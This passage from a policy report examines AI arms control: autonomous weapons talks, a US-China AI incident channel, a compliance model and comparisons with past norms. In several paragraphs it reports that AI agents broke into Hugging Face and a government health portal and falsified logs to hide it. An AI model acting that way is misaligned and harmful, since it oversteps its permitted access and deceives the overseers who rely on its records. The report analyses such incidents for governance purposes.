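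The understanding could still have an effect inside each country if the leaders turned it into orders. The Pentagon already has a directive that, with some exceptions, requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. A published Chinese directive of the same kind would be better evidence of restraint than a remark in an American interview. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He expects commanders to rely on the machine's recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions people must make.

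### The autonomous weapons talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Since 1980 it has restricted weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, through separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, so an army that uses one must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The parties have argued for more than a decade about whether to add a protocol with specific prohibitions.

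The seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Before the conference, the experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument but had not decided its legal force.

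Nearly 100 states supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

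The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any text has to satisfy the government that wants the least. The month before, in a UN General Assembly committee that needs only a majority, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations in Geneva would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, which left the parties to settle the text overnight.

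The same rule had produced an even weaker result at the previous review conference. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations, and says the parties agreed only to "consider proposals" over ten days of meetings in 2022. The United States had suggested a voluntary code of conduct, which few other states supported. The 2026 mandate goes further by requiring the experts to draft an instrument, but opponents of an instrument can block that draft in 2028 too.

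Human Rights Watch counted China among 40 countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons, but noted that China favoured a ban only on using them, which would leave it free to develop them. China has also defined these weapons narrowly, describing them in a 2018 paper as weapons that nobody can stop once started and that learn to exceed people's expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would restrict them little.

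Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the convention. Governments did this with land mines in the 1990s, after the convention's parties had agreed only to tighten the existing limits. Human Rights Watch recommends doing the same for autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could be as strict as its members liked, but it would probably begin without the United States, Russia and Israel, the critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense.

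Requiring consensus at least keeps those states in the talks, and it has occasionally produced agreement. In 1995 the convention's parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. Autonomous weapons are further along than those lasers were. Activists told reporters in Geneva that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own had already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely.

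Sweijs and Romansky conclude from earlier talks, including those on cyberspace, that states should be able to accept some proposed norms without accepting others. An international commission on cyberspace let governments embrace some of its norms and reject or abstain from others, which made it clearer where they agreed. Under this approach, a state in Geneva that opposed limits on anti-tank drones could still support a ban on weapons that target people. Sweijs and Romansky also want negotiators to move from general concepts to technical detail. They rate compliance with international law, the principle that states accept most readily, as hard to verify and enforce because nobody has specified what would count as a breach. The requirement that people can override or switch off a system is easier to verify, but they expect less agreement on it.

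### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China also agreed in 2026 on a confidence-building measure for accidents. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the announcement did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

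Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would set the threshold higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

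A government can report only what it knows, so Triolo argues that each country must first require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then need a common threshold for reporting to each other and technical staff to run the channel between them. The United States is not well prepared, because its main reporting duties are in state laws, and California's law has large gaps. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but it isn't clear that the rule covers a company whose own AI agent attacks someone else.

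The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much governments would depend on AI companies for information about an incident. OpenAI says the attack took place on 11–13 July, but that it did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, Chinese officials could have spent a week studying an attack from American computers while the US government had no explanation to offer. A channel between the two governments would at least have let Chinese officials ask for one, but American officials would have needed the power to get information quickly from every large developer in order to answer.

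Beijing would also have to believe the answer. Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, but a government that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to claim it was an accident. Computer logs might support an honest explanation, but the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Handing over fuller records could expose how a company's best model works or where its security is weak. Triolo therefore thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

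He expects it could remain useful when relations are tense, though earlier experience gives some reason for doubt. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who exchange routine notices might find it easier than ministers to keep talking, particularly if they have already dealt with a few minor incidents together.

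A channel between two governments also leaves out other countries harmed by AI incidents. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Executive Digest's *22 países querem inteligência artificial ‘sob controlo humano’* (2026) reports that 22 countries called in September for human control of AI and also wanted governments to share information about serious safety incidents.

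The White House had said that the dialogue would next meet by November. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether officials then held a session. After the summit, Bessent described an understanding between the two presidents about military AI, not agreed thresholds or staff for the channel.

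Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA before the summit that the most realistic goal was to begin discussing how each country sees the risks. The July break-ins would be a convenient place to start. OpenAI and METR have already published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack, so neither government would have to reveal secrets to discuss it.

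## When norms have held and when they have failed

In 2015 Russia endorsed a UN norm against attacking critical infrastructure. Within months, hackers whom Western governments later linked to Russian military intelligence cut power to parts of Ukraine. No country is known to have violated the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which is nearly sixty years old. Several researchers have compared agreements like these to work out why some hold and others fail.

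### What the existing frameworks have in common

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control depends on whether states want it and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes how inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilising it is. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but they are also much more useful to the states that have them. Most states have therefore renounced chemical weapons, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach.

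Whether a limit can work depends on how clear it is, whether states can reliably comply, whether they can check on one another, and how many of them need to take part. Poison gas shows why clarity matters. Before the First World War, governments had banned gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without technically breaking the rule. In the Second World War, European armies refrained from using gas against each other. The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, thought the simplicity of "no gas" helped, because a rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and when.

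Wasil and colleagues put more weight on verification. They studied five security agreements and found violations, or accusations of violations, in all five. But their cases also show the limits of inspection. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and international inspectors later confirmed the violation. In 2022 Russia stopped admitting American inspectors under New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but each then found it harder to check the other's compliance.

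Vermeer, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, argues that a rule needs lasting agreement among the people it affects. In the late 1970s the US National Security Agency persuaded academics to accept limited review of encryption research by discussing its concerns openly. That consensus faded as banks and online shops also came to need encryption. The remaining export controls failed to keep strong encryption from determined users, and they encouraged engineers to build deliberately weak options into technical standards. In 2023 researchers found flaws linked to that practice in a radio system used by emergency services.

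The three studies agree that a rule works better when others can see whether someone has broken it, but they differ over how much formal inspection this requires. Lamberth and Scharre note that the bans on land mines and cluster munitions have no inspectors, and that the superpowers relied on their own intelligence gathering to check several Cold War treaties. They also find that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it succeeds. In their view, states comply mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind.

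### A simple model of compliance

Much of this fits into one inequality. An actor keeps a norm if:

**B < p × (S + R)**

B is what the actor would gain from a breach, and p is the chance that others would detect the breach and identify the actor. S is the penalty they would then impose, and R is what the actor would lose if others gave up their own restraint. R is inside the brackets because rivals can't abandon their restraint in response to a breach they don't know about.

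The numbers below are invented and use an arbitrary scale. They show how the terms interact, not how large they are in reality.

| Invented example | B | p | S | R | p × (S + R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite test by a state with many satellites | 20 | 0.95 | 10 | 30 | 38 | Keeps the norm |
| The same test by a state with few satellites | 20 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | 14.25 | Breaks it |
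| Covert influence operation | 6 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | Breaks it |
| The same operation, certain to be exposed | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | Breaks it |
| The same operation, with likelier exposure and a heavier penalty | 6 | 0.6 | 12 | 1 | 7.8 | Keeps the norm |

In the anti-satellite example, B is the military value of the test minus the damage its debris does to the state's own satellites, since that damage occurs whether or not anyone identifies the culprit. Exposure is already almost certain, so better detection would add little. R matters most. A state with many satellites has a lot to lose if its rivals begin testing too, while a state with few has less to lose. To restrain a state with few satellites, others would have to raise the penalty from 10 to more than 16.

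For the influence operation, the penalty (S) matters most. Even if exposure were certain, the penalty and the lost restraint (R) would add up to only 5, against a gain (B) of 6. The real record is consistent with this, since exposure and sanctions did not stop Russia's Social Design Agency. R is small because the main powers already expect one another to run such operations. Platforms can also reduce B by removing false accounts before they find an audience. But the decision depends on what officials believe they are gaining, and the people running these operations have good reason to exaggerate their success.

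A penalty deters a state only if the state can avoid it by complying. Under a 2015 agreement Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then reduced its compliance as the sanctions tightened. American tariffs may have similarly weakened China's commitment to its promise about trade secrets.

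Including R has reasonable historical support. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Armies have also shown less restraint towards enemies who could not retaliate in kind. According to AI Safety Fundamentals, Japan used chemical weapons against China in the Second World War, but not against opponents who had their own.

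Governments could try to raise p through inspections, but these carry a security risk that the inequality leaves out. Monitoring that reassures a rival may also show it where to attack, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle to arms control. Better technology does not necessarily help, because a sensor that makes cheating easier to detect can also make espionage more effective (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021).

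Daley (2026) describes in *Proving the Negative* how, in 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. The two sides could not agree on how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

The model also leaves out people who would obey a norm out of conviction, even if they were sure nobody would find out. Most military doctors, for example, would presumably refuse an order to kill a wounded prisoner. Lamberth and Scharre treat the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 as a rare case in which a norm restrained states even towards opponents who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

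A mistake can also start the collapse of a norm, even when no government has decided that breaking it is worthwhile. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers accidentally hit central London after flying off course. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler began the Blitz, and the restraint collapsed.

The model also fails for actors who cannot be deterred, such as many terrorists. Those who want publicity benefit from being identified.

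### The cases compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the record of each case. "Cost of restraint" means what the actors most likely to break the rule give up by following it.

| Case | Clarity of the line | Visibility of a breach | Ease of attribution | Number of capable actors | Cost of restraint | Response to breaches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN norm on infrastructure | Medium | High for damage, low for access | Medium, often slow | Many | High in a conflict | Late sanctions and charges | Broken |
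| US-China promise on trade secrets | Medium | Medium | Medium | Two parties | Medium for China | Charges, later tariffs | May have helped for about two years |
| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | High | Low before use | High | Few | Low, perhaps rising for Russia | Not yet needed | No known breach |
| Space debris guidelines | High | High | High | Many | Low for most operators | Few penalties outside national licences | Compliance improving but too low |
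| Pledge against anti-satellite tests | High | High | High | Few | Low for most members | Public blame | No known test since 2021, effect unproven |
| Biological weapons ban | Medium | Low | Medium | Many | Low for most states | Slow and often private | Two large secret programmes, no proven use in war |
| Chemical weapons ban | Medium to high | High for large stocks | Medium | Many | Low to medium | Inspections, sanctions, lost rights | Declared stocks destroyed, repeated use |
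| Risk review in biology | Medium | Medium | High | Thousands of laboratories | Low to medium | Loss of grants | Widely accepted where public money pays |
| Screening of DNA orders | Medium | Low without test orders | High | Many suppliers | Medium | Weak so far | Patchy |
| Limits on AI in influence operations | Low to medium | Medium | Low to medium | Very many | Medium | Account bans, some sanctions | Often broken |
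| Risk assessments for AI models | Low to medium | Medium | High | Few at the frontier | Medium to high | Fines now possible | Published, but uneven |
| Human control of military AI | Low | Very low | Low | Many | High | None agreed | Too early to judge |

Several of these ratings are debatable. The UN infrastructure norm gets only a medium rating for clarity because it forbids damage but doesn't clearly cover gaining access without causing damage. Its visibility is also hard to rate, because everyone notices a blackout but an intruder can stay hidden for years.

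Nuclear weapons in orbit have a low rating for visibility because no one has a right to look inside a satellite. A reader could rate them higher, since American intelligence has watched the suspected Russian programme closely. Attribution is easy only in the sense that others can see who launched the satellite. Whether states now give up more by keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit depends on whether the reports about Russia's plans are accurate.

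For biological weapons, the "low" rating for the cost of restraint reflects what most governments appear to have believed, though Soviet leaders evidently disagreed. Attribution is rated medium because a secret laboratory usually has an obvious owner once someone finds it, while the source of an outbreak can be disputed for years, as it was after Sverdlovsk. The chemical weapons ban is rated higher for clarity because it adds lists of chemicals to a test of purpose like the one in the biological weapons ban.

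The norm against stealing trade secrets could reasonably be rated "failed", since something other than the norm may explain the fall in Chinese hacking. It is harder to judge how much governments would lose by giving up influence operations. These operations seem to change few minds, which suggests the loss would be small, but governments keep funding them. Writing an AI risk assessment costs a large company little, but delaying a profitable model because of the assessment's findings is expensive.

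How much actors had to give up separates the successes from the failures better than any other factor in the table. Rules held best where actors had little use for what they gave up, and worst where complying would have meant losing an advantage in a conflict. Obvious damage was not enough to overcome this in Ukraine, where the response took years. Making a rule legally binding did not reliably overcome it either. The Soviet Union built its largest biological weapons programme after signing a binding ban, while satellite operators increasingly follow mostly voluntary debris guidelines.

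It can be circular to conclude that a rule was easy to keep because a state kept it. For the orbital ban, there is independent evidence that it was easy to keep, since both superpowers had renounced orbital weapons before they signed the treaty.

Risk assessments for AI resemble laboratory review more than arms control, because both apply to organisations that can be located and that depend on permission or money that someone can withdraw. Human control of military AI is more like the norm against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but what counts as a breach is less clear and breaches are even harder to detect.

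### How well the analogies fit AI

Anyone who holds a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. Nobody can copy a rocket that way, although a government can regrow a biological arsenal from a few vials. Copying weakens both norms of conduct and restrictions on development, but it weakens restrictions more once a model is in circulation. Lamberth and Scharre explain that training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so chip controls have most of their effect before the model exists. Meta tried to limit who could use its LLaMA model, but someone leaked it on the message board 4chan.

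Copying a model weakens norms because more actors then have to follow them, and many of those actors have no reputation to lose. It also makes late detection much less useful. Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs, and warns that discovering a forbidden run after someone has copied the model would provide "information, not a warning". Others could still punish the violator, but they could not recover the copied model.

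Companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. This weakens norms between states, because a president can promise only what the law lets him require of companies. Norms that bind the companies directly are less affected, because there are few frontier developers, regulators can fine them, and customers can leave them. Restriction is easier in one respect, since a government can order a company to withdraw a closed model. Over time, though, companies that lose sales will press to have the controls removed, as American software firms did with encryption.

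Commercial use also makes any agreement harder to verify. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with fermenters. Silos are easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, while fermenters can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. A large AI data centre falls between the two. Its size and power consumption make it easy to find, but the same chips may serve customers one day and an intelligence agency the next. An inspector who examined what the chips were running closely enough to tell the difference could also learn a company's trade secrets. This is a problem for norms that need checking and for international caps on training, but less of a problem for a chip ban that one country enforces at its own border.

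Rapid change also weakens both approaches, especially rules built around a fixed number. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing power needed to reach a given level of accuracy on a standard image recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If language models improved at the same rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would after three years allow a model that would originally have needed sixteen times as much computing power. Such a limit would also miss the abilities that Daley says newer models can gain by reasoning for longer when they answer, without a new training run.

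Norms that describe a purpose tend to last longer. The ban on blinding lasers covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power, so better lasers have not made it obsolete. A duty to test models before release could last too, if someone keeps updating the tests. The slow pace of diplomacy is a more serious problem. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the later nuclear test ban, and Daley argues that AI would need much shorter cycles of joint testing.

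AI agents can cause harm without anyone telling them to, and this weakens norms of use most. In the July break-ins, no one was weighing B against p, S and R during the attack, so only norms about how companies run their tests could have helped.

Restriction helps with this problem only if it applies to the developers whose agents might escape. Limits on chip exports to China would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out. Keeping model weights secret would not have prevented it either, because nobody had stolen the model. A pause on the most capable models could have prevented it, but it would also have stopped a great deal of harmless work.

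AI may also offer less reason for mutual restraint than nuclear weapons did. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, but according to AI Safety Fundamentals, there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being strategically valuable. Daley argues that a government expecting a temporary lead to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring. In the model, such a government would see a very large B and a small R, since it wouldn't expect to need its rivals' restraint for long. These incentives weaken norms between the leading powers and any treaty that would restrict those powers. They don't much weaken controls that one country imposes on another, and may make such controls more tempting.

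### What the choice of cases hides

All of these comparisons rest on a few well-known cases that researchers did not pick at random. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Wasil and colleagues studied existing agreements, which excludes the many that governments never concluded. Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare historically". If they are right, a list of treaties contains mostly the unusual situations in which agreement was possible, and it will make agreement on AI look easier than it is.

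Relying on familiar examples can also make the prospects look worse. Studies of arms control focus mostly on the US-Russian relationship, whose treaties have often broken down in public. An analysis in War on the Rocks looks at a broader range of cases and finds that states have reached agreements even when relations were tense, and that people often misunderstand how a violation affects an agreement. A serious breach need not make the rest of a treaty worthless, as the destruction of declared chemical weapons shows.

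Hidden breaches distort the record in a more predictable direction, because the rules whose breaches are hardest to detect tend to look more successful than they are. In 1985, the table's entry for biological weapons could have read "no proven large programme", even though the Soviet organisation Biopreparat then employed tens of thousands of people. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence of compliance with a rule against anti-satellite tests, which radar would reveal, than with a promise that humans will approve decisions inside a military computer system.

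Even when states do hold back, the norm may have little to do with it. States had other reasons to avoid anti-satellite tests and biological weapons. To isolate a norm's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar states facing the same temptation, some bound by the norm and some not. Few such comparisons exist, and states that join an agreement usually differ from those that refuse. Most of the governments that pledged not to test anti-satellite missiles, for example, had never tested one.

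The table cannot correct for this. It has twelve rows, several involve the same three or four governments, and anyone rating the earlier cases already knows how they turned out. Vermeer ends his own comparison with a similar caution, quoting the researcher Matthijs Maas: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". The table can help identify conditions missing from a proposed AI rule, but it can't give the probability that the rule will work.
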